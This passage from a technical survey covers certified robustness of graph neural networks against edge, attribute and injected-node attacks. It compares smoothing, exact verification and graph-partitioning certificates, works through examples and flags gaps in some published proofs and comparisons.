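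For binary attributes, the budget allows at most r controlled nodes, with at most r_a attribute bits added and r_d deleted across all of them. The edges stay fixed. A noisy copy can come from both the clean and the edited graph only if the method selects every controlled node, which happens with probability p^r. On the remaining share of copies, Δ = 1 − p^r, the worst-case classifier always predicts y for the clean graph and never for the edited one.

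The defender removes this share from the votes and applies the 2020 certificate to the rest. Write b(s) for the lower bound that the 2020 method gives on the edited graph when y has a share s of the clean votes. The prediction is certified if

$$
(1-\Delta)\; b\!\left(\frac{p_y-\Delta}{1-\Delta}\right)>\frac12 .
$$

If p = 1, the noise affects every node and the formula reduces to the 2020 certificate. If the method blanks the selected nodes instead of adding noise, the condition becomes p_y − Δ > 1/2, the same as for blanking alone.

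The next table compares three kinds of noise for an attacker who deletes 40 words from one paper. The word noise deletes each word with probability 0.9 and adds none. The vote shares follow from the formulas.

| Noise | What a paper with 51 words keeps | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Word noise on every node | About 5 words | 99.26% |
| Word noise on 80% of nodes | About 5 words, or all 51 with probability 0.2 | 99.56% |
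| Blanking of 80% of nodes | None, or all 51 with probability 0.2 | 70% |

Hierarchical noise needs the highest vote share of the three, but it gives the network more of the data, which can make its votes more accurate and more consistent. A fifth of the papers stay intact, and the others keep a few words.

In the main graph experiment, Scholten and colleagues certified a smoothed GAT on Cora-ML against this attack, with 40 deleted words at one node. They tried many noise settings for each method, used 10,000 noisy copies for each certificate and plotted certified accuracy against clean accuracy. Without smoothing, the GAT classified about 80% of papers correctly. Adding noise to every node kept clean accuracy high but certified fewer correct predictions than blanking, which had lower clean accuracy. Hierarchical noise reached combinations of clean and certified accuracy that neither baseline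 matched, for example with p = 0.81. Hierarchical noise also did at least as well as the baselines for five added and 15 deleted words at one node, and for 40 deleted words across two nodes.

The number of controlled nodes remains tightly limited because p^r must exceed 1/2. With p = 0.81, the limit is three nodes, no matter how consistent the votes are. The certificate also does not take the graph's structure into account, so a controlled node next to the target counts the same as one far away.

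### Certifying against injected nodes

An injected node brings its attributes and edges into the graph together. Lai and colleagues let an attacker inject ρ nodes, each with arbitrary attributes and at most τ edges. Their node-aware bi-smoothing deletes each node (by removing all its edges) with probability p_n and each individual edge with probability p_e.

An injected node is harmless if the noise isolates it from the rest of the graph. This happens if the noise deletes the node itself, or if the node survives but loses all τ edges. Each edge disappears if the noise deletes either the edge or the node at its other end, which has probability p_e + p_n − p_e p_n. The probability of isolating all ρ injected nodes is therefore at least

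$$
\tilde p=\left(p_n+(1-p_n)\,(p_e+p_n-p_ep_n)^{\tau}\right)^{\rho}.
$$

In the worst case, the runner-up c wins every copy in which an injected edge survives. The prediction is certified if

$$
\tilde p\,(p_y-p_c+1)>1,
$$

which is possible only if p̃ exceeds 1/2.

Suppose an attacker injects ten nodes with five edges each. Edge deletion alone with p_e = 0.9 removes all 50 edges with probability 0.005, which is far too low for a certificate. Adding node deletion with p_n = 0.9 raises p̃ to 0.952, so y needs a lead of only about five percentage points over the runner-up.

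The limit τ matters because a surviving injected node is harmless only if all its edges disappear. As τ grows, p̃ falls towards p_n^ρ. With p_n = 0.9 and no limit on edges, the defender could certify robustness against at most six injected nodes, compared with 141 when τ = 5 and p_e = 0.9.

Lai and colleagues tested a GCN on Cora-ML with τ = 5. For poisoning, they trained a separate model on each of 1,000 noisy graphs. For evasion, they used one model and 100,000 noisy copies of the graph. The "include" version lets these models vote on isolated nodes, and the "exclude" version makes them abstain. The "exclude" certificate also assumes that the attacker adds no more edges to any existing node than that node already has. Bagging, one of the baselines, trains models on random subsets of the nodes.

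| Certified accuracy on Cora-ML | No attack | 3 injected nodes | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evasion** | | | | |
| 2020 method | 80.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bi-smoothing | 73.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 72.9% |
| **Poisoning** | | | | |
| 2020 method | 83.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bagging | 74.4% | 35.4% | 16.3% | 0% |
| Bi-smoothing, include | 77.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 35.1% |
| Bi-smoothing, exclude | 81.9% | 66.6% | 58.7% | 55.4% |

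### How much of the graph survives

The evasion results look almost too good, since injecting ten nodes lowers certified accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is probably because the classifier hardly uses the graph. Lai and colleagues report an average certified radius of 100.6 injected nodes, counting misclassified papers as zero. With p_e = p_n = 0.9, the formula allows at most 141 nodes for a correctly classified paper. Roughly 73% of papers are classified correctly, so the average could be at most about 103. At these settings, an edge remains only if the noise deletes neither the edge nor either of its end nodes, which has probability 0.001. A noisy copy of their Cora-ML graph would keep about eight of its 8,416 edges.

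Nearly every vote would then rest on the target's own words. A network that uses only those words is immune to injected nodes in an evasion attack, even without smoothing. Lai and colleagues therefore count a setting as useful only if its clean accuracy is higher than such a network's. The benefit of bi-smoothing for evasion is the gap between the two accuracies, so the 72.9% alone is little evidence of that benefit.

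For poisoning, the comparison is less clear, because injected nodes can also affect the training of other models. The settings that certify well differ from those that perform best against a real attack. When Lai and colleagues injected 50 nodes into Cora-ML with an existing attack, an undefended GCN's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 76.4%. The accuracy of the "include" version with p_e = 0.1 and p_n = 0.7 fell only from 81.4% to 80.8%, but this version certified no predictions against even ten nodes. With p_e = 0.8 and p_n = 0.9, it certified 31.1% against ten nodes, but its clean accuracy was 57.1%.

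Sampling is also a bigger constraint for poisoning, because each vote requires training a model. With 1,000 votes, the smoothed classifier often abstains when the top two classes have similar vote counts. Lai and colleagues attribute the sharp initial drop in certified accuracy to these abstentions and find that using more votes reduces them.

### Controlling existing nodes and their edges

The theorem for bi-smoothing covers only injected nodes, but node deletion can also give a joint certificate for existing ones. Suppose the attacker controls r nodes other than the target and may rewrite their attributes and change any edges attached to them. If the noise deletes all r nodes, what remains of the clean and edited graphs is the same for the target. The argument from message interception then applies with

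$$
\Delta=1-p_n^{\,r}.
$$

With p_n = 0.9, a prediction needs 60% of the votes to be safe from one such node and 77.1% to be safe from three. No prediction can be guaranteed safe from more than six. The number of edges does not need to be limited. The drawback is again that most of the graph is lost, since only 1% of edges survive node deletion at this setting, even if p_e is zero.

### Work since 2023

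Most later work tries to improve on bi-smoothing by changing other parts of the method. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) certifies more nodes by assuming that the attacker must use the same edited graph against all of them. In *AGNNCert*, Li and Wang (2025) replace random noise with a fixed division of the graph and report higher certified accuracy than bi-smoothing, without limiting how many edges each injected node can have. Bi-smoothing was still competitive against poisoning in 2025, when the edge-division method in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* did better than the "include" version of bi-smoothing but worse than the "exclude" version at τ = 5.

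The 2026 experiments with the rewiring step in *AuditVotes* cover only edge edits between existing nodes. Combining this step with bi-smoothing to recover the lost edges would break the proof, which requires isolated nodes to have no effect on the others. An attacker could give an injected node the same words as the target, and rewiring might then link the two after the noise had separated them. A safe version would have to leave isolated nodes unconnected, but at p_n = 0.9 these make up more than 90% of the graph. Rewiring would also invalidate the formulas for message interception, because a controlled node's attributes could create new routes to the target.

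## Verifying a given network without random noise

Verification methods analyse the weights of one trained network, which the defender can deploy unchanged. Unlike smoothing, they use no random sampling, so their guarantees are deterministic.

These methods bound the worst-case margin. Let s_y(A, F) be the network's score for class y at the target node. If the network predicts y on the clean graph, its worst-case margin over another class c is

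$$
m(c)=\min_{(A',F')\in B(A,F)}\big[s_y(A',F')-s_c(A',F')\big].
$$

The prediction is robust if m(c) is positive for every other class. An exact verifier determines whether this holds and, if not, returns a harmful edit. An incomplete verifier only computes a lower bound on m(c). The prediction is proven robust if this bound is positive for every other class, but a negative bound is inconclusive.

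### Attribute edits and a relaxed network

Zügner and Günnemann's 2019 certificate assumes that the edges are fixed, so each round of message passing multiplies the node vectors by known matrices, a linear operation. The only nonlinear step is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Finding the exact minimum is still hard, because each ReLU can be on or off and each attribute must be 0 or 1.

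Their method relaxes both conditions. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between R < 0 and S > 0. The output h should equal z or 0, whichever is larger, but the method lets it lie anywhere in a triangle:

$$
h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le \frac{S\,(z-R)}{S-R}.
$$

With R = −1 and S = 3, for example, an input of 0 can produce any output from 0 to 0.75. If R and S have the same sign, the ReLU is always on or always off and needs no relaxation. The method also lets attributes take any value between 0 and 1. With these relaxations, the problem becomes a linear program, in which the objective and constraints are linear. Its minimum is never higher than the true minimum, because every real attack still satisfies the constraints. Zügner and Günnemann proved that fractional attributes do not loosen the bound, since some optimal solution uses only zeros and ones. All the looseness comes from the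 triangles, which shrink as R and S get closer.

For the first hidden layer, the method finds the tightest possible R and S. It ranks the word edits by their effect, keeps at most q per node, and then adds up the Q largest of those. For deeper layers, it uses interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit for each number through the calculation.

Solving a linear program for every node would be slow, so the method uses duality. Every minimisation of this kind has a dual, a maximisation problem whose feasible solutions all have values at or below the minimum. Any feasible guess with a positive value therefore rules out a switch to class c, without solving either problem. Zügner and Günnemann give a formula for a good guess, so computing a certificate takes roughly as much computation as running the network once per class. The guess also suggests which words an attacker should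 edit. If these edits change the real network's prediction, they prove that the prediction isn't robust. For some nodes, the method can't prove either that the prediction is robust or that it isn't.

The defender can also train the network to increase the bound by adding a penalty whenever the bound falls below a chosen margin. In some cases this made the network about four times as robust, with little loss of accuracy.

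### Edge edits and PageRank

Bojchevski and Günnemann certified edges for a close relative of APPNP, which uses PageRank to average class scores H computed from each node's own attributes. The margin at target t is

$$
\sum_v \pi_t(v)\,\big(H_{v,y}-H_{v,c}\big),
$$

where π_t(v) is the share of time that a random walker who keeps restarting at t spends at node v. Edge edits change π but not H, so the attacker's aim is to steer the walker towards nodes that favour c.

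For local budgets, the exact search uses policy iteration. The algorithm starts from any permitted set of edge flips and calculates the reward a walker can expect from each node, where nodes that favour c more give a larger reward. At each node it then chooses the flips, up to the local budget, that most improve the walker's reward, and it repeats both steps until nothing changes. For a given pair of classes, the worst graph is the same for every target, so with seven classes, at most 49 runs certify the whole graph.

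Local budgets would also make a joint certificate simple for this model. Since π is never negative, the worst attribute edits at a node are those that most reduce its own score difference, whatever the edges are. The defender could bound this difference at each node and then run policy iteration with the bounds in place of H. This would not work with a global attribute budget, because the attacker's choice of which nodes' attributes to edit would depend on how the new edges change π. The method also does not extend to message-passing networks, which mix edges and attributes in every round.

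### Products of unknowns

A GCN layer computes the product ÂHW. If only the attributes are uncertain, Â is a matrix of known numbers. If the edges are uncertain too, the layer multiplies unknown entries of Â by unknown entries of H, and the linear program above no longer applies. Edge edits alone cause the same problem from the second round on, because the hidden vectors then depend on the edges. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues note in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024) that this makes it hard to reuse the efficient bounds developed for ordinary networks.

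Degree normalisation also complicates verification, because one uncertain edge makes several entries of Â uncertain, and they all change together. For example, a node with three neighbours has a degree of 4 in the GCN formula, which counts the node's link to itself. Adding a fourth neighbour raises the degree to 5, which lowers the weight of the node's own vector from 1/4 to 1/5 and the weight of each existing neighbour by about 11%.

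A small example shows what happens when a method ignores this link. The target node t has the value 2, and another node, u, has an uncertain attribute x between 1 and 3. The edge between them is also uncertain, and neither node has other neighbours. One GCN layer, with a learned weight of 1, replaces t's value with a weighted sum of 2 and x.

| Edge | Weight of t's own value | Weight of u's value | New value of t |
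|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Present | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Uncertain, with intervals | 1/2 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 1 to 3.5 |

The true range is 1.5 to 2.5. Interval arithmetic gets a minimum of 1 by combining t's weight from the graph with the edge and u's weight from the graph without it. No graph has both weights. If the network labels t "genuine" whenever t's value exceeds 1.25, the prediction is robust, but the interval bound is too low to prove this.

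The bounds get looser with depth. On Cora, Liu and colleagues measured the gap between upper and lower bounds in a three-layer network that sums the vectors of each node's neighbours. With one edge deletion allowed, the average gap rose from 0.58 after the first layer to 91.94 after the third, even though the bounds took the budget into account.

### Enclosing every possible output

Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024), in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, avoid much of this looseness by keeping track of which numbers depend on the same unknown. In the example above, let α be −1 if the edge is absent and 1 if it is present, and write x as 2 + β, with β between −1 and 1. The two weights are then 3/4 − α/4 and 1/4 + α/4, and the new value of t is

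$$
2\left(\tfrac34-\tfrac{\alpha}{4}\right)+(2+\beta)\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac{\alpha}{4}\right)=2+\tfrac14\,\beta\,(1+\alpha).
$$

The terms that contain only α cancel, leaving the true range of 1.5 to 2.5. A set described by a polynomial in this way is called a polynomial zonotope. The product of two polynomial zonotopes is exactly another polynomial zonotope, so the method can handle products of uncertain matrices.

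The method also approximates the activation function and the inverse square root of the degree, replacing each with a polynomial plus an error term large enough to cover the difference. It allows an uncertain edge to have any weight between 0 and 1. The final set therefore contains every possible output, but usually some impossible ones too. The prediction is certified if y has the highest score throughout the set; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

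The threat model gives each attribute an interval and lists the uncertain edges, any number of which can change at once. A list of 20 edges therefore covers about a million graphs. The computation grows polynomially but steeply with the length of the list. For three rounds of message passing, the number of terms can grow with the ninth power of the number of uncertain edges, so doubling the list can multiply the number of terms by 512. Merging terms saves time but loosens the enclosure.

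Ladner and colleagues tested joint changes to edges and attributes on two sets of protein graphs, Enzymes and Proteins. They made some of the existing edges uncertain, keeping enough edges fixed for the graph to stay connected, and let every normalised attribute shift by up to 0.001. They chose this small limit because counterexamples were easy to find for larger shifts. They verified almost all the sampled Proteins graphs but fewer of the Enzymes graphs, which are smaller. On Cora, whose attributes are binary, they varied only the edges.

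### Searching for an attack

An exact verifier can hand the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, a program that optimises linear objectives when some variables must be whole numbers. Hojny and colleagues give each uncertain edge a variable a that is 0 or 1. To remove the product of a and a hidden value x, which lies between l and u, they introduce a new variable p and require that

$$
l\,a\le p\le u\,a,\qquad x-u(1-a)\le p\le x-l(1-a).
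$$

If a = 0, these conditions force p to be 0, and if a = 1, they force p to equal x. The linear conditions therefore represent the product exactly. Each ReLU gets a similar on–off variable. The solver first allows fractional values to get a quick bound, then fixes one variable at a time to 0 or 1 until it has either found an attack or ruled one out.

The search goes faster when l and u are close together, and the attack budget helps to tighten them. Suppose a node adds up the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from its neighbours, and the attacker can delete two edges. At least three values remain, so the minimum sum is 6, whereas a bound that ignores the budget would allow all five to be deleted and give 0. Hojny and colleagues calculate budget-based bounds before the search, and in one version also update them as the solver fixes edges and uses up the budget. In their small example, the range shrinks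 from [−9, 9] to [−4, 9] with the budget and to [−1, 4] with the updates. On Enzymes, calculating the budget-based bounds before the search cut the average solving time from 606 to 231 seconds. Updating them during the search brought no further gain on Enzymes but did help on robust graphs in MUTAG.

The formulation can include attribute edits, with local and global budgets, but the experiments cover only edges. They also test each prediction against just one alternative class. That is enough for MUTAG, which has two classes, but a "robust" result on Enzymes, which has six, is not a full certificate. Solvers also work with rounded numbers, so a mathematically exact method can still give wrong answers when run. Hojny and colleagues excluded problems on which two solvers, SCIP and Gurobi, gave contradictory answers.

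GNNev, the verifier by Liu and colleagues, also covers networks that take the mean or maximum of their neighbours' vectors. For the mean, the number of remaining neighbours becomes another unknown. GNNev uses a solver to check whether any permitted input gives another class a score at least as high as that of y. It starts with only the last layer, using precomputed bounds for that layer's inputs. If no attack is possible within these loose bounds, the prediction is robust and the search ends. Otherwise GNNev adds the previous layer and repeats the check, and any attack found with all layers included is real.

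On Cora, GNNev completed verification for all 2,708 papers with a budget of ten deletions, taking about eight seconds per paper. Verifying whole graphs was harder, and with a budget of five deletions it finished only 152 of the 600 Enzymes graphs within the five-minute limit per graph. Both results are for the simpler test against one alternative class.

One attribute in the Amazon fraud-detection dataset is the length of a username, which a fraudster can easily change. When GNNev let only this attribute vary, between 1 and 10, it found successful attacks on 29.1% of the tested nodes for a network that averages over each node's neighbours.

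Liu and colleagues tested edge and attribute edits separately, although GNNev can handle both at once. In their node classification tests, the attacker could add edges only from a random list with one possible new edge into each node. The result is exact for that list but does not cover other edges. A longer list makes the search much slower, and allowing every possible edge into one Cora paper would add all 2,707 other papers to the problem.

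### A faster search for edges alone

Roblight, from Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, does without a general-purpose solver. It marks every edge the attacker could change as unknown and then repeats three steps:

1. Run the network on the graph closest to the original that fits the decisions made so far. If the prediction changes, this graph is an attack.
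2. Use interval arithmetic to bound the scores over all the remaining graphs. If y always wins, no attack exists in this branch.
3. Otherwise choose an unknown edge, preferably near the target, and search the cases with and without it separately. The case that differs from the original graph uses up one edit.

Roblight also tightens the intervals by changing the order of operations. Suppose an uncertain neighbour has the vector (1, 1), and the next step subtracts the second entry from the first. If the method bounds the sum over neighbours first, each entry contributes between 0 and 1, so the interval for their difference is −1 to 1. If it subtracts first, the neighbour contributes 0 whether or not the edge exists. This reordering works for sums and means but not for maxima.

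Lu and colleagues tested four-layer networks against every alternative class, for budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions. For the network that uses sum aggregation, Roblight solved 10,826 of 10,832 problems on Cora within the five-minute limit, while GNNev solved 8,122. Roblight also found exact robustness radii of up to 11 deletions. A single deletion was enough to change the prediction for 580 of the 2,708 Cora papers.

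The table lists the largest or hardest tests of each method.

| Method | Network | Graphs | Edits in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues | GCN, three rounds | Proteins, up to 238 nodes | Deletions from a list, with every attribute shifting by up to 0.001 |
| Hojny and colleagues | Sum, three rounds | Enzymes, 33 nodes on average | Additions and deletions, up to 10% of the number of edges |
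| Liu and colleagues | Sum, mean or maximum, three rounds | Yelp, 45,954 nodes, but at most 200 within reach of a target | Edges or attributes, with up to 50 deletions on Cora |
| Lu and colleagues | Sum, mean or maximum, four rounds | CiteSeer, 3,312 nodes | Up to ten deletions |

Only the first row has results for joint edits, and that method isn't exact. None of these tests combines added edges with attribute edits, or deleted edges with a budget of word edits.

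Roblight's search is exact because the network gives a definite answer once every edge is decided. With uncertain attributes, a range of inputs would remain even then, and interval arithmetic might not settle the answer. Extending Roblight to attributes would therefore require both input intervals and branching on individual words or, for continuous attributes, on whether each ReLU is on or off. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Roblight is faster than GNNev but point out that mixed-integer methods, unlike Roblight, can produce a record of the proof for a separate program to check.

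## Splitting the graph and counting votes

Verifying a network through its weights becomes slow as the number of uncertain edges and attributes grows. Splitting the graph into parts avoids that analysis and still gives a deterministic certificate. The defender runs the base classifier on each part and returns the class with the most votes. If each edit can change only a few parts, a class with a clear majority still wins after a limited number of edits.

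### How many votes an edit can change

A hash function such as MD5 turns text into a large number, and always gives the same number for the same text. To divide the edges into T groups, the defender joins the identifiers of each edge's two nodes into one string, hashes it, and uses the remainder after dividing the hash by T as the group number. Part t contains every node with all its attributes, but only the edges in group t.

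An edge's group depends only on the identifiers of the two nodes it connects, so an attacker who adds or deletes an edge changes only one group. Knowing the hash function doesn't help the attacker, because the bound holds even when every edit lands in a different group.

Suppose class y gets N_y votes and its closest rival c gets N_c. If an attack changes M parts, y loses at most M votes and c gains at most M. So y still wins if N_y − M is larger than N_c + M, or equal to it when y wins ties. The largest number of changed parts that the prediction is sure to survive is

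$$
M_{\max}=\left\lfloor\frac{N_y-N_c-b}{2}\right\rfloor,
$$

where b is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise. If 22 of 30 parts vote for y, the other eight vote for c and y wins ties, the prediction survives any seven edge edits. Since M_max is at most half the number of parts, the defender needs many parts to certify many edits, but each part then has fewer edges.

### Crossing edge groups with attribute groups

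*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to classify whole graphs. To cover attribute edits, it also hashes each node's identifier to assign the node to one of T_f groups. Each part then keeps the attributes of one group and sets all the others to a fixed value such as zero. For a joint certificate, it combines each of T_s edge groups with each of the T_f attribute groups, which gives a grid of T_s × T_f parts with one row per edge group and one column per attribute group.

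An edge edit changes one row, which has T_f parts. Rewriting a node's attributes changes one column, which has T_s parts, no matter how many of the attributes change. An attacker who edits r_e edges and the attributes of r_x nodes can therefore reach at most r_e rows and r_x columns. These cross in r_e r_x parts, which would otherwise count twice, so the number of changed parts is at most

$$
M=r_eT_f+r_xT_s-r_er_x .
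$$

With 30 groups of each kind, there are 900 parts. If the vote is 700 to 200, the prediction survives 250 changed parts, provided it wins ties. Changing five edges and four nodes affects at most 150 + 120 − 20 = 250 parts, so the certificate just covers this attack. If the rival wins ties, the limit is 249 and the certificate does not cover it.

Xia and colleagues limit only one kind of edit at a time, which in this example allows eight edges or eight nodes. Li and Wang attribute a simpler joint bound to GNNCert for when T_s and T_f both equal T. It allows at most M_max/T edits in total, rounded down. That is eight edits in this example, because the bound counts the crossings twice. The table shows the largest number of nodes each bound allows for the same vote.

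| Edges edited | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes, crossings counted once | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Nodes, simpler bound | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The improvement is small in this example but grows with the lead. For a unanimous vote of 900 parts, the simpler bound covers 15 edits, while the grid calculation covers nine edges and eight nodes.

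The defender can certify still more edits by checking where in the grid the votes against y lie. Suppose each row has 23 or 24 votes for y and the rest for the rival. Changing a row can then reduce y's lead of 500 by at most 48, because only the votes for y can switch to the rival, and each switch reduces the lead by two. Ten edge edits reduce the lead by at most 480, so the prediction survives ten edits instead of eight. Xia and colleagues proved that their bound is tight without knowledge of the base classifier, but their proof lets the attacker corrupt any set of parts, whereas an attacker in the grid can reach only whole rows and columns.

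Their main theorem, as printed, also has a small error. It sometimes allows one changed part too many, for example when y leads by one vote and wins ties. The proof gives the correct limit, which matches the formula above and the version in Li and Wang.

### Results for whole graphs

Xia and colleagues tested their method on eight datasets with 30 groups of each kind. They trained the base classifier on parts of the training graphs, which let them certify many more predictions than training on whole graphs. On MUTAG, dividing only the edges gave 92% certified accuracy against one edge edit. Clean accuracy fell by at most three percentage points on six datasets and by at most 15 on the other two.

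The joint results appear as heatmaps of certified accuracy, with the two edit budgets on the axes. The colour scale reaches 0.9 for MUTAG but only 0.14 for Enzymes, which is below the roughly 0.17 that random guessing would score on its six classes. Each part in a grid of 900 contains very little information. The average graph in Proteins has 39 nodes and 73 edges, so a part would contain about 2.4 edges and the attributes of 1.3 nodes.

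The paper also proposes a version for node classification that treats the region around the target node as a separate graph. An attack with up to five edge edits reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 76% to 2%, while the divided version was 68% accurate on the same edited graphs. This result is evidence of robustness to one attack, which was designed for the ordinary network, and is not a certificate. A certificate would also have to account for the nodes that a new edge brings into the region.

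### The smoothing baseline

For edge edits, GNNCert certified more predictions than the 2020 smoothing method and two others in most tests. But Xia and colleagues ran the 2020 method with both flip probabilities at 0.3, to match the noise in Wang and colleagues' method. Bojchevski and colleagues explain that equal probabilities reduce their noise to the older kind, which ignores sparsity. On DD, a set of protein graphs averaging 284 nodes, a p+ of 0.3 gives each node about 85 random neighbours in addition to its five real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues had used unequal probabilities even on the small molecules of MUTAG.

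The results for MUTAG are also odd. The 2020 method and that of Wang and colleagues now add the same noise and use the same architecture, so their base classifiers should be about equally accurate, but Xia and colleagues report 67.9% for the first and 88.9% for the second. This gap suggests a difference in training or implementation.

The small number of noisy copies also limits the baselines. With 1,000 copies and an error probability of 0.001, a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of 0.9931. This bound certifies at most nine edge edits in a two-class problem under the smoothing formulas, while 30 edge groups can certify up to 15. A million copies would raise the smoothing limit to 27. In another test, Xia and colleagues cut the number of copies to 30 to match their own method and found that the certified sizes dropped sharply. This drop was inevitable because even a unanimous vote of 30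 copies can certify only one edit.

The difference in computing time is more informative. On NCI1, a set of about 4,100 graphs, testing took 22 seconds with GNNCert and 920 seconds with the 2020 method.

### Whether the 2020 method covers joint edits

According to Xia and colleagues, earlier certificates for graph classification covered only edge edits. Li and Wang say the 2020 method gives separate guarantees for edges and attributes. Their comparison table lists a joint guarantee as possible for node classification if the method is adapted, and as unavailable for graph classification.

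The four-radius certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues covers joint edits for any base classifier, including one that classifies whole graphs, so both accounts are wrong about the joint guarantee. The confusion may have arisen because the paper's joint experiments covered only single nodes.

GNNCert's grid counts rewriting all of a node's attributes as a single edit, whereas the 2020 method counts each changed bit separately. GNNCert's certificate also has no error probability, because the division of the graph is fixed and the defender classifies every part.

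### Node classification with one-way edges

A node classifier needs a vote on the target's label from every part, so each part must include the target. In AGNNCert, Li and Wang propose two ways to divide the graph. The edge-centric version divides the edges as described at the start of this section and keeps every node's attributes in every part. If a node u has d edges, they fall in at most d parts. In all other parts, u is isolated and cannot send messages to other nodes. Rewriting u's attributes can therefore change the vote in at most d parts, and the same holds for injecting a node with d edges.

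This is a weak guarantee against nodes with many links. Putting all of a node's edges in one part doesn't work, because each edge has two ends, usually in different groups. Suppose u is in group 2 and its neighbour w is in group 1. A part with every edge that touches group 1 would include the edge between u and w, so u's attributes could still reach other nodes through w.

The node-centric version solves this by splitting each edge into two directed edges. Each directed edge carries messages one way and goes into the group of the node that sends them. All of a node's outgoing edges are then in one group, so its attributes can reach other nodes only within that group, no matter how many links it has.

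Editing the edge between u and w now changes two parts if u and w are in different groups. In u's part, w receives messages but sends none, so the edit affects only w. In w's part, the edit affects only u. At most one vote can therefore change for any target.

| Edit | Votes changed, edge-centric | Votes changed, node-centric |
|---|---|---|
| Add or delete an edge | 1 | 1 |
| Rewrite another node with d links | up to d | 1 |
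| Inject a node with d edges | up to d | 1 |
| Rewrite the target itself | up to all T | up to all T |

For the first three kinds of edit, the prediction is safe if the votes changed add up to at most M_max. The last row does not appear in the theorems.

The node-centric proof also requires that a node's outgoing edges don't affect the strength of its messages. The form of GCN that Li and Wang describe meets this requirement because each node averages the vectors it receives. A network that scales messages by the sender's number of outgoing edges does not. An injected node with many links would then change that number for each of its neighbours, and could therefore change votes in many parts.

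### When the target is the edited node

Li and Wang state their bounds for any target and any set of edited nodes, but their proof shows only that an isolated node doesn't influence other nodes. If the target itself is edited, its prediction can change in every part, including the parts where it is isolated. The appendix of the full version of AGNNCert proves the margin condition but doesn't address this case.

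The stated bound fails for a simple base classifier that labels an account "spam" whenever the account's own profile contains a certain word. A spammer with two links whose profile contains the word is labeled "spam" in all 30 parts, which gives an M_max of at least 14. Removing the word flips all 30 votes, but the theorem's bound is two changed votes in the edge-centric version and one in the node-centric version. The theorem therefore certifies a prediction that the edit reverses.

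The joint guarantee therefore covers edits to edges anywhere in the graph and to the attributes of other nodes, but not to the target's own attributes. This excludes an attack that Li and Wang use to motivate their work, in which fake users alter their own profiles.

The defender could hide the target's attributes in most parts, as GNNCert's grid does. On a sparse graph, this leaves the network little information with which to classify the target. In a 30 by 30 grid, the words of a paper in Cora-ML would appear in 30 of the 900 parts, and the words of each of its six or so neighbours would reach it directly in only one part. In almost all the other parts, the network would receive no words relevant to the paper.

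### Where the large certified sizes come from

Li and Wang report about 70% certified accuracy for node classification with a budget of 200 edits. That budget requires at least 400 parts, but the average paper in Cora-ML has only about six links, so it is isolated in at least 394 of them. The same base classifier receives the same words in each of these parts, so it must make the same prediction.

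More generally, if a node has fewer links than half the number of parts, the vote always returns the class the network gives the node without any links. This is true of both versions, because in the node-centric version the node receives messages in at most as many parts as it has neighbours.

If the graph is split into 420 parts and the target node has six links, at least 414 votes agree, so the prediction survives more than 200 edits elsewhere in the graph, whatever the network has learned. But the proof doesn't cover edits to the target's own attributes, which decide the prediction, so an attacker who can rewrite the target's words doesn't need to change any edges.

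As with bi-smoothing, voting is worthwhile only if it has higher clean accuracy than a network that ignores edges. Li and Wang do not report this comparison. On Cora-ML, an ordinary GCN reached 73% accuracy, compared with 70% for the edge-centric voting version and 68% for the node-centric one. For most papers in the dataset, the two voting figures measure how well the trained network classifies a paper from its own words.

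### The comparison with bi-smoothing

Bi-smoothing randomly deletes nodes and edges to certify predictions against injected nodes. Li and Wang allowed each injected node five edges and ran bi-smoothing with 50,000 noisy copies, using the best of nine noise settings. The edge-centric version of their method certified about as many nodes as bi-smoothing, and the node-centric version certified many more. This attack doesn't edit the target, so the gap in the proof doesn't affect the comparison.

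| Certification time in seconds | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PubMed | Amazon-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN, no certificate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Bi-smoothing | 1,658 | 1,943 | 60,589 | 15,792 |
| Edge-centric | 7.35 | 8.36 | 44.91 | 35.29 |
| Node-centric | 7.45 | 8.40 | 42.69 | 36.41 |

On PubMed, bi-smoothing took almost 17 hours, while the divided graph took less than a minute. Training took about 17 to 19 seconds per pass over the Cora-ML data for all three defences, compared with 0.03 seconds for the ordinary GCN.

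The speed advantage is real, but the certified accuracy is harder to interpret because, at their largest certified sizes, both methods come close to classifying each paper from its own words alone. The comparison therefore shows little about how well either method protects a classifier that depends on the graph.

### Isolated nodes in a whole-graph average

An isolated node sends no messages, but a graph classifier usually still includes its vector in the average over all nodes. If every part includes every node's attributes, changing one node's attributes can therefore change every vote.

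The published description of AGNNCert handles this only in the node-centric version, which removes all nodes outside a part's own group before averaging. The proof for the edge-centric version covers edge edits but not attribute edits. For this reason, the later version for training data, in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, removes isolated nodes from the edge-centric parts. With that step, rewriting a node with d links again changes at most d parts.

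Removing the other nodes also removes most of the edges. In the node-centric version, an edge is kept only if both its ends belong to the same group. With 30 groups, only about 2.4 of the 73 edges in an average Proteins graph remain across all the parts, not counting links to an artificial node that collects messages. But accuracy on Proteins was 75% with or without the division, so the ordinary GCN apparently gained little from the edges in that dataset.

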